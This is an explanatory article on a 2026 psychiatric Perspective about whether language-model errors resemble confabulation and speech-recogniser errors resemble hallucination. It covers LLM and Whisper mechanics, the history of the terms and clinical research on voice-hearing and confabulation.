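# Do language models confabulate and speech recognisers hallucinate? The June 2026 Perspective by de Boer and colleagues

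## The article and the two kinds of system it compares

Text-generating software sometimes produces statements that are false or that nothing in its input supports. A chatbot may give the wrong birthday for a real person, and a program that transcribes recordings may insert a sentence that nobody spoke. Engineers call both errors hallucinations. Psychiatrists use that word more narrowly, for a sensory experience without a corresponding external stimulus. They use confabulation for a false memory or account that a person produces without intent to deceive and without recognising it as false. Some psychiatrists now ask which of these terms, if either, fits each kind of machine.

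In June 2026 Janna de Boer, Iris Sommer and colleagues published "Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?" in the journal NPP–Digital Psychiatry and Neuroscience. The article is a Perspective, which is an opinion format, and contains no new experiment. This account of its claims relies on a report by the news site News-Medical. De Boer and colleagues argue that the errors of large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, resemble confabulations. They consider the text that automatic speech recognition (ASR) software invents functionally closer to hallucination, and use OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper as their example. They limit both parallels to behaviour, call them provisional, and do not infer that machines and patients share any form of consciousness.

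The authors approach the subject from clinical psychiatry. Sommer is a professor of psychiatry in Groningen. The University of Groningen's notice *Stevin Prize for Iris Sommer* credits her with being among the first to map the brain areas active when people hear voices, and with an AI application that predicts relapse from speech. *Acoustic speech markers for schizophrenia-spectrum disorders* (2023), by de Boer, Voppel and colleagues, including Sommer, studied recordings of 142 patients and 142 matched controls to see what the sound of speech adds to diagnosis.

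### How a language model writes

An LLM handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software picks one, usually a probable one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again on the longer sequence. An answer of 200 tokens takes 200 such rounds. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, in which the bar means "given":

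P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the network over a very large body of text and adjust it to give a higher probability to each token that came next, a process that does not check whether sentences are true.

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. The model was working normally. A date in the requested format is the sort of text that follows such a question, and the model can produce one whether or not its training text ever linked Kalai's name to a date.

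It is tempting to blame mistakes in the training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that errors would arise even if there were none. They divide all plausible strings of text into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and consider the simpler task of telling the two apart in an even mixture. Any language model can do this task after a fashion, if one labels a string "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The rate at which the model generates errors then has a floor:

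error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures how far the model and the training text differ in the total probability they give to the strings above the threshold, and the paper argues that ordinary pretraining keeps it small. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small too, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. When the data contain no pattern that separates right answers from wrong ones, the misclassification rate approaches one half, and the minimum error rate approaches 100%. One consequence is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model just after pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

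Kalai and colleagues set out the limits of their proof. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no such errors, and neither does one that only recites an error-free training text, but both are poor models of language. The result holds for any method that fits a model to the distribution of text, not only for methods that write one token at a time, so the familiar explanation that a chatbot "only predicts the next word" misidentifies the cause.

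Writing token by token can still make errors worse, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer first, then justified it with at least one more false claim. When the researchers asked each model about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%, so missing knowledge cannot fully explain these errors.

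Developers could in principle remove much of this in the second stage, post-training, where they refine the model's answers. Kalai and colleagues point to the tests developers use to compare models, most of which award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. On such a test, even a guess with one chance in 365 of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance, so a developer who optimises for the score will get a model that guesses. A fluent false answer therefore requires no separate fault, because the same procedure produces the true answers.

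### How Whisper turns sound into text

Whisper works from a recording, and *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. The software cuts the audio into 30-second segments and converts each into a spectrogram, a grid of numbers that shows, at steps of 10 milliseconds, how much energy the sound has in each of 80 frequency bands. A neural network called the encoder turns this grid into a sequence of vectors, a compressed description of the sound. A second network, the decoder, writes the transcript from that description.

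The decoder writes one token at a time, as an LLM does, with each new token depending on those before it. But every probability in the product above now also depends on the audio, so Radford and colleagues call the decoder "an audio-conditional language model". Its first tokens identify the language, the task (transcription or translation into English) and whether to add timestamps; the words come after them. For a segment without speech, the correct output is a special "no speech" marker. The researchers found the probability of that marker too unreliable by itself to identify silent segments, so they combined it with the average probability of the tokens in the output.

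During training they also sometimes gave the decoder the transcript of the preceding audio, hoping it would use this context where the sound was ambiguous. This is sensible, since a human typist who hears a muffled word also relies on the rest of the sentence. But it means that a transcript has two sources, the recording and the language prior, which is the text the model would rate as likely before taking the present input into account.

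The training data strengthen the second source, sometimes in ways the developers did not want. Radford and colleagues collected 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet, about a third of it, by OpenAI's count, in languages other than English. They call the approach weak supervision. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) explains that this means nobody guarantees the accuracy of the transcripts. The team discarded pairs in which the spoken and written languages did not match, except those with English text, which it kept as translation examples. It also removed transcripts that looked like the output of other speech recognisers, for example because they were all in capitals or contained no commas. When the team manually checked the sources with high error rates, it still found many transcripts that were incomplete or misaligned with the audio.

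Many of the online transcripts used to train Whisper included the speaker's name, so early versions learned to supply names too. These names were plausible but almost always wrong, because 30 seconds of audio rarely reveal who is talking. Radford and colleagues removed the behaviour by briefly training the model further on transcripts without names.

Later versions of Whisper use more training data. OpenAI's *Whisper* page for the large-v3 model reports 1 million hours of weakly labelled audio and 4 million hours transcribed by an earlier Whisper model. The team had removed machine-made transcripts from earlier training data, but they make up most of the large-v3 set. Unless a filter caught it, text that the earlier model invented could have entered the new set as correct. OpenAI nevertheless reports 10% to 20% fewer errors for large-v3 than for its predecessor. Whisper is still widely used,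 and a faster variant had about 7.8 million downloads in a single month of 2026.

On the *Whisper* page for that faster variant, OpenAI's developers hypothesise that the models invent text because they mix predicting the next word with transcribing the audio. They report no test of this there. The hypothesis fits a little poorly with the comparison that de Boer and colleagues draw, because it puts the origin of the error in the part of Whisper that most resembles an LLM. Radford and colleagues suggest something similar in the original Whisper paper. They observed that larger models made fewer "perception-related errors", such as confusing words that sound alike, while the persistent errors, including transcripts with no relation to the audio, seemed to them "decidedly non-human/perceptual".

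### How "hallucination" entered AI

"Hallucination" was a favourable term when it entered computing. Eric Mjolsness used it in his 1986 doctoral thesis, and it became established through work on faces in surveillance footage, which are often too small to recognise. In *Hallucinating Faces*, Baker and Kanade (2000) combined several 12 by 16 pixel images of one face into a single image of 96 by 128, with 64 times as many pixels as each input. They wrote that "the additional pixels are, in effect, hallucinated".

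Their method looks for the sharp image G₀ that best explains the blurred image G, by minimising a sum of two terms:

− ln P(G | G₀) − ln P(G₀)

The first term grows when the sharp image, blurred again, fails to match what the camera recorded. The second grows when the sharp image departs from what the program has learned about faces from a collection of photographs. Eyebrows and lips came out clearly although the input held little evidence for them. The learned expectations helped only where they applied, and on a set of miscellaneous pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, the method did worse than ordinary interpolation. Baker and Kanade later used "hallucination" as the name for this whole type of algorithm in *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them* (2002), and still meant it as praise.

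Text researchers gave "hallucination" its negative sense. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, record how it spread as neural networks began to write fluent sentences that did not match their input. In machine translation the word usually meant output unrelated to the source sentence, and in summarisation it meant content that the original document did not support. *Why we need to be careful with LLMs in medicine* (2024) recounts how wider public attention came around 2022 with ChatGPT. The word then came to cover almost any confident falsehood from a chatbot. The negative sense has since reached image processing, where Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, warn of software that cleans up a noisy scan and adds a lesion the patient does not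 have.

Most authors cite the definition of hallucination in the survey by Ji and colleagues: generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Ji and colleagues justify borrowing the word on the grounds that a hallucination feels real to the person who has it, and hallucinated text looks well founded. The resemblance is looser than it sounds, because a clinical hallucination deceives the person who has it, while hallucinated text deceives a reader. Kalai and colleagues keep the word but remark that the error "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience".

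Ji and colleagues use "faithfulness" for agreement with the source and "factuality" for agreement with the world, so a summary that accurately repeats a mistake in the original is faithful but not factual. They illustrate the difference with a news text which states that the American regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that gives the year as 2021 contradicts the source, which they call an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine is an extrinsic hallucination, because the source does not mention the trials, but the added claim may well be true.

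Usage beyond this is unsettled, so a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used. Kalai and colleagues apply "extrinsic" to output that contradicts the training data or external reality, a stricter test than absence from the source. Xia and colleagues find no universally accepted definition and propose a narrow one for medical scans, under which an invented lesion is a hallucination, a missed lesion an "illusion" and an invented organ a "delusion". Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues (2025), in *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, count every artificial patient record that matches nobody in the real population as a hallucination. By that definition, 99.1% of the records in their study's median data set were hallucinations, but they did almost no harm to the predictions that other programs drew from the data.

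De Boer and colleagues compare two kinds of system whose outputs are judged by different standards. When a chatbot answers a question without a document, its only source is the question itself, so its answer is judged against the facts. Whisper always has a source, and its transcript is judged by whether it matches what was said. The transcript is wrong if it includes a sentence that nobody spoke, even a true one, and right if it accurately records a speaker's false statement. An LLM that summarises a document also has a source to which it can be unfaithful, so its errors are hard to place in a division by type of system.

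## Hallucination and confabulation in psychiatry

Only the patient can observe a hallucination. A psychiatrist infers it from the patient's description of a voice, for example, or from seeing the patient reply to an empty chair. Confabulation is easier to check, since relatives or hospital records can show that an account is false, but its definition also requires the speaker to believe the account, which others cannot observe directly. De Boer and colleagues limit their parallels to behaviour, and so set aside the part of each clinical definition that concerns experience or belief.

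A hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, whereas an illusion is a misperception of a real stimulus. Someone who mistakes a coat on a door for an intruder has an illusion, while someone who sees an intruder in an empty, well-lit room is hallucinating. The two are harder to distinguish when a person hears a sentence in noise, such as the hum of a fan, because the sound is real but contains no words.

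A delusion is a false belief held firmly despite evidence against it. A person can hear a voice and know that nobody is there, or be certain that the neighbours are plotting without hearing anything unusual. The distinction can affect treatment. *Better Than Mermaids and Stray Dogs?* (McCarthy-Jones, Thomas and colleagues, 2014), a review that Sommer co-wrote, reports that doctors in some countries, including the Netherlands, start antipsychotic drugs only in people who have both hallucinations and delusions.

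### Hearing voices

In psychosis, the most prominent kind is the auditory verbal hallucination, which is hearing a voice when no one is speaking. Woods, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Experiences of hearing voices*, collected descriptions from 153 people through an online questionnaire. One respondent began hearing demons at about age 20. The demons screamed that God hated the respondent, who often could not concentrate on anything else. Hearing the screams was a hallucination, while any conviction that real demons had passed judgement would have been a delusion.

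Most participants (81%) heard several voices, and 69% heard voices with personal characteristics such as an age, a gender or intentions. The content was often hostile. Abusive or violent voices were much more common than voices that mainly gave negative commands, which only 5% reported. *Through the looking glass* sorted examples from 73 voice-hearers by theme and found controlling messages in 45%, friendly ones in 38%, shaming ones in 35% and threatening ones in 22%.

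Voices also tend to be repetitive. Woods and colleagues cite Nayani and David's 1996 interviews with 100 patients, who typically heard repetitive, emotional utterances that grew more numerous and complex over the years. They also cite an analysis of descriptions from 199 patients, 86% of whom heard voices that were repetitive, gave commands or gave a running commentary. Surveys that recruit outside hospitals find milder experiences. Almost a third of the participants in the online survey reported positive emotions, and the 26 who had never received a diagnosis were less likely to associate their voices with fear.

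In the same survey, about 46% of participants described voices that were like thoughts, or partly like thoughts and partly like sounds. One wrote of "a silent scream". Woods and colleagues ask whether some voices are less like perception than like imagination that the person cannot control. If so, the textbook definition of a hallucination as a "sensory experience" fits only some of the people whom psychiatrists describe as hallucinating.

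### Inner speech and expectation

One of the two main explanations of hearing voices is that a person's own verbal thought can seem to come from somebody else. When a person talks, the brain sends commands to the muscles of the mouth and throat, and a signal based on those commands, called the corollary discharge, to the regions that process sound. The signal predicts what the person is about to hear and dampens the response to it, which helps the brain tell the person's own speech from other people's. Silent speech in the head may produce a similar signal. If that signal fails, according to this theory, the verbal thought lacks the usual sign that it is the person's own.

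Whitford, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Corollary Discharge Dysfunction to Inner Speech*, tested this by recording electrical activity at the scalp. They compared 55 patients with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders who currently heard voices, 44 who did not, and 43 healthy people. Participants heard "ba" or "bi" through headphones at a moment marked by a moving line on a screen. In some blocks of trials, they also had to imagine saying one of these syllables at exactly that moment, without moving their mouths. The researchers measured the N1, an early electrical response that is larger for louder sounds.

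In healthy people the N1 was smaller when the imagined syllable matched the one in the headphones. The researchers expected no such reduction in patients who heard voices, but in these patients a matching syllable produced a larger N1 than passive listening did. The researchers suggest that inner speech makes sounds more noticeable to these patients, which could make it harder for them to tell internal speech from external sound.

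The result supports the theory, but not very specifically. Patients without current voices also responded abnormally, as their N1 shrank when the syllables differed. Within that group, 28 people who had heard voices in the past did not differ measurably from 15 who had not. Across all patients, the severity of voices correlated only weakly with the abnormal response to a match (rank correlation 0.22). The experiment also measured responses to a real syllable rather than a hallucinated one.

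*Inner Speech* discusses an older objection, that voices often sound like other people and say things the hearer would not say. A possible reply is that inner speech already contains many kinds of voice. Another older objection is that thinking in words is not an action, so the brain has no commands on which it might base a prediction. In response, *Voices and Thoughts in Psychosis* cites recordings of muscle activity during inner speech. *Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis* finds some evidence, though inconsistent, that the predictive signal for speech is impaired in people who hallucinate.

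The other main explanation makes expectation the cause. On this view all perception combines the signal from the senses with what the brain already expects, much as Baker and Kanade's program weighed a blurred picture against what it had learned about faces. *Anomalous Perceptions and Beliefs* describes how the brain should weight each source by its reliability. For a simple quantity such as loudness, the rule is:

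percept = (a × expectation + b × evidence) / (a + b)

Here a is the reliability the brain assigns to its expectation and b is the reliability it assigns to the senses. Suppose a listener expects a voice at loudness 10 while the ears register 0. If the brain wrongly treats the expectation as nine times as reliable as the ears, the normal calculation makes the listener hallucinate a voice at loudness 9.

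Several findings support this account. *The role of expectancies and emotional load in false auditory perceptions* reports that expectation increases false perceptions of sound unusually strongly in patients with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* reviews experiments that induce hallucinations by teaching people to expect a stimulus. It is less clear which expectation matters. In some studies discussed in *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech*, hallucination-prone people seem to expect speech in any noise, while in others they rely too heavily on cues from the experimenter.

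*The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* points out that the two explanations are hard to combine. In the inner-speech theory, the brain's prediction is too weak to dampen a signal, whereas in the expectation theory it is so strong that it overrides the senses. Both may be right about different people. McCarthy-Jones and colleagues argue that no single mechanism accounts for the variety of voices, and propose five subtypes, including voices based on inner speech, memories, heightened alertness to threats and hearing loss. A comparison between Whisper and hallucination therefore can't be more exact than the account of hallucination it relies on. Whisper has a language prior that could outweigh the audio, but no obvious counterpart to inner speech.

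### What counts as confabulation

A person who confabulates believes the false account, unlike a liar, who knows the truth and intends to deceive. Confabulation and lying can look alike to others, and according to Psychiatric Times, people sometimes mistakenly think a confabulating patient has malicious intentions.

The border between confabulation and ordinary false memory is less sharp. Healthy people who are pressed for details of a half-forgotten holiday will supply some that are wrong. In a review, the neurologist Armin Schnider (2003) counts these errors as provoked confabulations, the kind that questioning can elicit, but notes that profound confusion about present reality occurs only after brain damage.

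Unlike delusion, confabulation usually concerns what the person has done, is doing or is about to do, but patients can defend it just as firmly. One of Schnider's patients, in hospital in Berne, believed he was in Bordeaux. He admitted that the view from the window did not look like Bordeaux, but added, "I am not crazy, I know that I am in Bordeaux!" Psychiatrists usually class Capgras syndrome, the conviction that an impostor has replaced a familiar person, as a delusion, but *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* includes it among confabulations.

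Doctors first described confabulation in Korsakoff's syndrome, in which a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), typically after years of heavy drinking, damages memory and learning far more than other mental abilities. Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes a patient, C, who was 61 when a neighbour found him collapsed on the pavement in the early 2000s. In hospital, C said he had worked as an aircraft technician the year before, a job he had actually held about 30 years earlier. He said he had recently married a woman in Lancaster, but they had long been separated. He also said his brother had emigrated, although the brother was visiting him every week.

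C's answers came from roughly the same period of his life but did not fit any single moment in it. He gave the year as 1976 and his age as 42, but he named Richard Nixon, who had left office in 1974, as president of the United States, and Margaret Thatcher, who did not take office until 1979, as British prime minister. At another interview he named Carter as president.

Confabulation also occurs in dementia. *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease* gives the example of a patient who says she spent the weekend at a friend's house when she was in hospital the whole time. According to *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia*, confabulation is rarer in Alzheimer's disease than in some other dementias, such as frontotemporal dementia.

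Clinicians commonly separate provoked confabulations, which answer a question, from spontaneous ones, which need no prompt. *Forms of confabulation* (Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues, 2012), a study by Schnider's group in 29 patients with severe amnesia, distinguishes four forms. Intrusions are wrong words that patients add when recalling a memorised list, and momentary confabulations are false recollections in conversation. In behaviourally spontaneous confabulation, patients act on their false ideas and are disoriented. Ten of the 29 patients had this form, and five of them repeatedly tried to leave the hospital for work. Fantastic confabulation, which defies common sense, appeared in one man, who said that soldiers had landed in his garden by helicopter to kill him because he was a spy.

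A patient can show much of one form and little of another. The man with the spy stories gave 21 false answers on a questionnaire, more than anyone else, but had only one intrusion in the word test. Another patient had seven intrusions and one false answer. An explanation that works for one form may therefore fail for another.

### Why patients confabulate

The best-known explanation is that patients fill gaps in their memory. Karl Bonhoeffer proposed it in 1901, suggesting that patients do this to avoid embarrassment. Arnold Pick later suggested that the process is automatic, much as vision fills in the eye's blind spot. Some later writers say that patients confabulate because they wish to improve on an unhappy situation, and many confabulations are pleasant. Others are grim. One patient in Nahum and colleagues' study believed he had to arrange a funeral for his wife and daughter, who were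 both visiting him regularly.

Schnider's group tested the idea that patients confabulate to fill gaps in memory by asking them about things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "Where is Premola?" No patient could have remembered an answer, but those with spontaneous confabulations invented no more answers than patients with amnesia who did not confabulate. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* treats such results as a refutation of the gap-filling idea, and adds that patients do not confabulate in every area where their memory is poor.

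Recovery is also difficult to explain with the theory, because a patient can stop confabulating while the gaps in her memory remain. One of Kopelman's patients, a 47-year-old secretary, confabulated profusely on admission and stopped within about a month. About two months later her IQ was 115, but her score on a memory scale was still below 50.

Nahum and colleagues did find some support for gap-filling in momentary confabulation. Patients who explained more of the non-existent things also gave more false answers on the questionnaire, with a correlation of 0.69. But this link depends heavily on one of the 15 patients who have both scores. Without the man with the spy stories, the individual scores printed in the paper give a correlation of about 0.30. Only five of the 25 patients who faced the invented names explained any of them. Most of these patients were therefore less ready to fill a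 gap than DeepSeek-V3, which gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday.

According to a second group of theories, the memories are real but misplaced in time. In 1972 Berlyne described momentary confabulation as "true memory displaced in time", and C's job as an aircraft technician fits this exactly. In *Distorted Temporal Consciousness and Preserved Knowing Consciousness in Confabulation*, La Corte, George and colleagues (2011) report a patient who confabulated about their own past, present whereabouts and future, but not about general knowledge. This is what one would expect if the fault lay in the sense of personal time. Another of Kopelman's patients, AB, did confabulate about general knowledge, but she also had cancer, which may have contributed to her symptoms.

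Schnider's own theory is close to this group, but he argues that the patient's difficulty is in sensing whether a memory applies now, rather than in knowing when it was formed. One of his patients, a tax accountant, walked out of the hospital because he was convinced that a taxi was waiting to take him to a meeting with the county's financial director. He remembered such meetings correctly, but a process that Schnider calls reality filtering, which normally keeps people from mistaking old habits and plans for current reality, had failed.

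To measure it, his group shows patients a long series of pictures and asks them to point out those that come up a second time. About an hour later they see the same pictures in a new order, and must again point out only repetitions within the current series. Every picture is now familiar, so familiarity no longer helps. The score compares false alarms (FP), relative to correct answers (hits), in the two runs:

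confusion = FP₂ / hits₂ − FP₁ / hits₁

If a patient has 30 hits in each run, with 3 false alarms in the first and 18 in the second, the score is 18/30 − 3/30 = 0.5. In Nahum and colleagues' study, patients who acted on their confabulations averaged 0.52, and the other patients averaged 0.18.

In a further task, patients predicted which of two faces would have a black disc on its nose. When the disc did not appear, they were supposed to switch to the other face. Patients who acted on their confabulations stayed with the old choice 74% of the time, against 24% for the others. According to Schnider's *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (2013), they learned the original association about as well as other patients with amnesia, but did not learn from an expected event that failed to happen. Schnider traces this to the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the brain above the eyes, where some cells in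 monkeys respond specifically when an expected reward does not arrive. Recordings in healthy people suggest that the filter acts 200 to 300 milliseconds after a memory is activated, before the person consciously recognises its content, so a patient would have no opportunity to doubt the memory.

This is the best-tested of the theories, but most of the evidence comes from the group that devised both the theory and the tests. Schnider also limits the theory to patients who confuse reality and act accordingly, and to a relatively small share of those who give false answers in conversation. Most people with the typical brain damage never develop lasting confusion of this kind.

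The remaining explanations concern how people search their memory and check what they retrieve. In the strategic retrieval account of Moscovitch, Gilboa and others, a cue brings up the wrong memory and a faulty check fails to reject it. Gilboa's group found that confabulating patients also got details wrong when they retold fairy tales and Bible stories. These errors are hard to explain as confusion about when something happened, because such stories have no date in the patient's life. Schnider objects that the account does not specify how the brain would recognise a true memory, or why patients are so sure about the present.

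Related research links confabulation to damage in the frontal lobes, which help to control thought. Kopelman attributes the persistence of C's confabulation to marked shrinkage there. In Nahum and colleagues' study, the patients who were slowest at switching between two tasks gave the most false answers, and switching speed alone explained 70% of the variation in the questionnaire scores. Once the researchers had accounted for the reality-filtering tests, switching speed did little to identify the patients who acted on their false ideas.

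No single theory explains all of this, and Nahum and colleagues conclude that momentary confabulation has several causes. Gap-filling may be one of them, but it is not part of the definition. Someone who says that a chatbot confabulates because it fills gaps in its knowledge relies on a disputed theory of the human disorder.

### A broader sense in philosophy

Philosophers such as William Hirstein and Lisa Bortolotti also apply the word "confabulation" to healthy people who sincerely give ill-grounded reasons for their own behaviour. For example, a shopper who habitually takes the rightmost item on a shelf might be asked why she chose one jar from a row of identical ones, and answer that it was better quality. She never knew that the jar's position had influenced her, so she has not lied or forgotten anything. She gives a reason that would make sense of her choice and believes it was her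 real one.

In this broader sense, the fault in a confabulation is that it has poor grounds. The shopper's explanation would still be ill-grounded if it happened to be right, whereas a clinical confabulation has to be false. The broader sense also doesn't require amnesia or brain damage, so it is easier to apply to a machine than the clinical one, but "sincerely" still implies that the speaker believes what she says.

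## The argument that language models confabulate

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", which it said was completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007. None of the models searched the web. Kalai did complete the dissertation at Carnegie Mellon, but in 2001 and under a different title. All three chatbots invented a citation in the correct form and on roughly the right subject.

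De Boer and colleagues class errors of this kind as confabulations. Step by step, the argument is:

1. A hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, so only something that perceives can hallucinate.
2. An LLM that handles only text perceives nothing.
3. Confabulation is plausible gap-filling without intent to deceive.
4. LLM errors fill gaps, are coherent and change under leading questions.
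5. Therefore "confabulation" fits these errors better than "hallucination" does.

The conclusion only ranks two words. It could be true even if "confabulation" fitted an invented citation badly, provided that "hallucination" fitted it worse.

### The 2023 version

Much of this argument appeared earlier, in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, by Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023). They object that "hallucination" credits an LLM with perception, which they take to mean conscious awareness of a sensory input. In their view the model does not see something that is absent, but makes something up. They weigh the two words as follows:

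| Term | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Widely understood; conveys that the model creates something | Suggests sensory perception; implies consciousness or subjective experience |
| Confabulation | Describes how LLMs generate content from patterns and context; does not imply consciousness | Less widely understood; less evocative |

Smith and colleagues' comparison is lopsided because they list two substantive faults in "hallucination" but criticise "confabulation" only for being less familiar and less vivid. They also define confabulation as the production of a false memory without asking whether an LLM has memories that could be false.

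They also compare LLMs to a left brain hemisphere that works unchecked. Patients with damage to the right hemisphere are often unaware of their own deficits. Their left hemisphere then dominates, and it is literal, inclined towards order and too optimistic about itself. Similarly, an LLM has a great deal of information but may state falsehoods with confidence. In this comparison, a person who checks the output takes the place of the missing right hemisphere.

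This is weak anatomically, because research on confabulation points to the orbitofrontal cortex and the frontal lobes more widely, rather than to one side of the brain. The advice to have a person check the output is sensible, but it doesn't depend on any difference between the hemispheres.

Smith and colleagues also suggest that LLMs make things up because they choose words partly at random. Randomness can explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, but not why all of them were wrong. A model that always picked the most probable token would still give a date, but it would be the same one each time.

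De Boer and colleagues reach the same conclusion about LLMs but base it on behaviour, and they name features of the errors that others can check. Their separate diagnosis for speech recognisers is more novel, because Smith and colleagues considered only LLMs and rejected the term "hallucination" altogether.

### Whether a language model perceives

The claim that LLMs perceive nothing was easier to make in 2023 than it is now, because many current chatbots also accept photographs and speech. As Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), software can represent an image as a sequence of tokens. The network can then process these tokens together with the words of the question.

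Suppose a chatbot receives a photograph of an empty table and describes a cup on it. If perception requires conscious experience, the chatbot has not hallucinated, but neither has Whisper when it transcribes a sentence that nobody spoke. If perception only means extracting information from a signal, both systems perceive, and both errors look like hallucinations. De Boer and colleagues need this weaker, functional meaning for their claim about Whisper, so they can't require conscious experience when they discuss chatbots.

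The functional meaning still separates the imaginary cup from the invented dissertation title. The photograph showed whether there was a cup, but the question about Kalai did not contain the title. The distinction therefore depends on the error, not on whether the system can read images. A chatbot that can read photographs may still invent a citation, and "hallucination" describes that error as poorly as it would in a text-only model.

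### Gaps and memories

LLMs do fill gaps. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three answered incorrectly. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude said it was an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Most of the patients whom Schnider's group asked about invented names did not explain any of them, so gap-filling may describe chatbots better than it describes those patients.

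It is less clear where the gap lies when a model gets a citation wrong. Published works tend to appear online many times, for example on the author's own page and in other people's reference lists, so a model's training text should usually contain the title more than once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does. If so, the network failed to reproduce the right title even though it was in the training text, which resembles a failure of recall more than a lack of knowledge.

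Confabulating patients mostly get their own lives wrong, whereas LLMs mostly get general knowledge wrong, such as the title of a dissertation. The theory that patients confuse the dates of real memories therefore explains little about the invented title, because a chatbot has no student years at Carnegie Mellon to misdate. Patients who get details of a fairy tale wrong are a closer clinical comparison.

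Even writers who favour the word "confabulation" disagree about whether it covers an invented citation. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, agree with Smith and colleagues that it is the better general term, but divide the errors further. They asked the model LLaMA-2 to describe detritivores, animals that feed on dead matter, and then to cite a source. It named a paper that does not exist and summarised it. They classify this as source amnesia, in which a person remembers a fact but not where it came from. In their example of confabulation, ChatGPT wrongly stated that the original paper on an image-recognition program had left out a certain formula. They acknowledge that their categories overlap, and the overlap is considerable here because LLaMA-2 invented a source as well as failing to recall one.

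In *On LLM "Hallucination" vs "Confabulation"* (2025), a published exchange with the chatbot Claude, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad avoids this problem by setting memory aside. He thinks "confabulation" is the right word for some LLM errors, but points to Capgras syndrome and to Cotard syndrome, in which patients believe they are dead or do not exist. On a common view, such patients are trying to explain a strange feeling, for instance that a wife's face no longer seems familiar. Harnad acknowledges the difficulty that Claude, unlike these patients, feels nothing. The difficulty is worse for an invented citation, because there is no odd event for the false title to explain.

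### Belief and intent

A person who confabulates believes what they say, as Schnider's patient in Berne believed that he was in Bordeaux. DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, gave a different birthday on each attempt. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats such conflicting answers as a sign that the model has no stable belief, but still calls them confabulations. A person who gave three different birthdays in a row would more naturally seem to be guessing.

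Leading questions show a similar difference. Berberette and colleagues asked Google's chatbot Bard for two times the derivative of 3x², and it correctly gave 12x. They then asked whether the answer was wrong and gave a reason to doubt it, and Bard replaced it with an incorrect one. De Boer and colleagues count this as a similarity to confabulation, and questioning can provoke false memories. But Bard abandoned a correct answer, whereas the patient in Berne did not back down even when the evidence was against him. Harnad remarks that developers have trained Claude to admit error at once and apologise. Berberette and colleagues classify the effect as suggestibility, which they treat as separate from confabulation.

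The absence of intent to deceive is weak evidence that language models confabulate. Psychiatrists include it in the definition to distinguish confabulating patients from liars, a distinction that applies only to speakers who are able to lie. A stopped clock shows the wrong time without any intent to deceive, but nobody would say that it confabulates. If an LLM has no intentions, it meets the condition as trivially as the clock does. If it has something like intentions, somebody must find out what they are before ruling out deceit. Berberette and colleagues define confabulation as misleading output "generated with the intention of accurately fulfilling the user's prompt", but explain that they mean "intention" metaphorically.

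### What the appeal to behaviour concedes

De Boer and colleagues reply to such objections that the behaviour is similar even though the mechanisms differ. This reply leaves memory, belief and a self out of the comparison, but these distinguish confabulation from other ways of being wrong. A patient who confabulates, a witness who lies and a student who bluffs in an exam can all give the same false answer in the same confident tone, so a listener who hears only the answer cannot tell them apart.

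The reply also uses a different standard from the one applied to "hallucination". Critics objected to that term on the grounds that an LLM has no perceptions, which is a claim about what happens inside it. If only behaviour counts, they can no longer make that objection.

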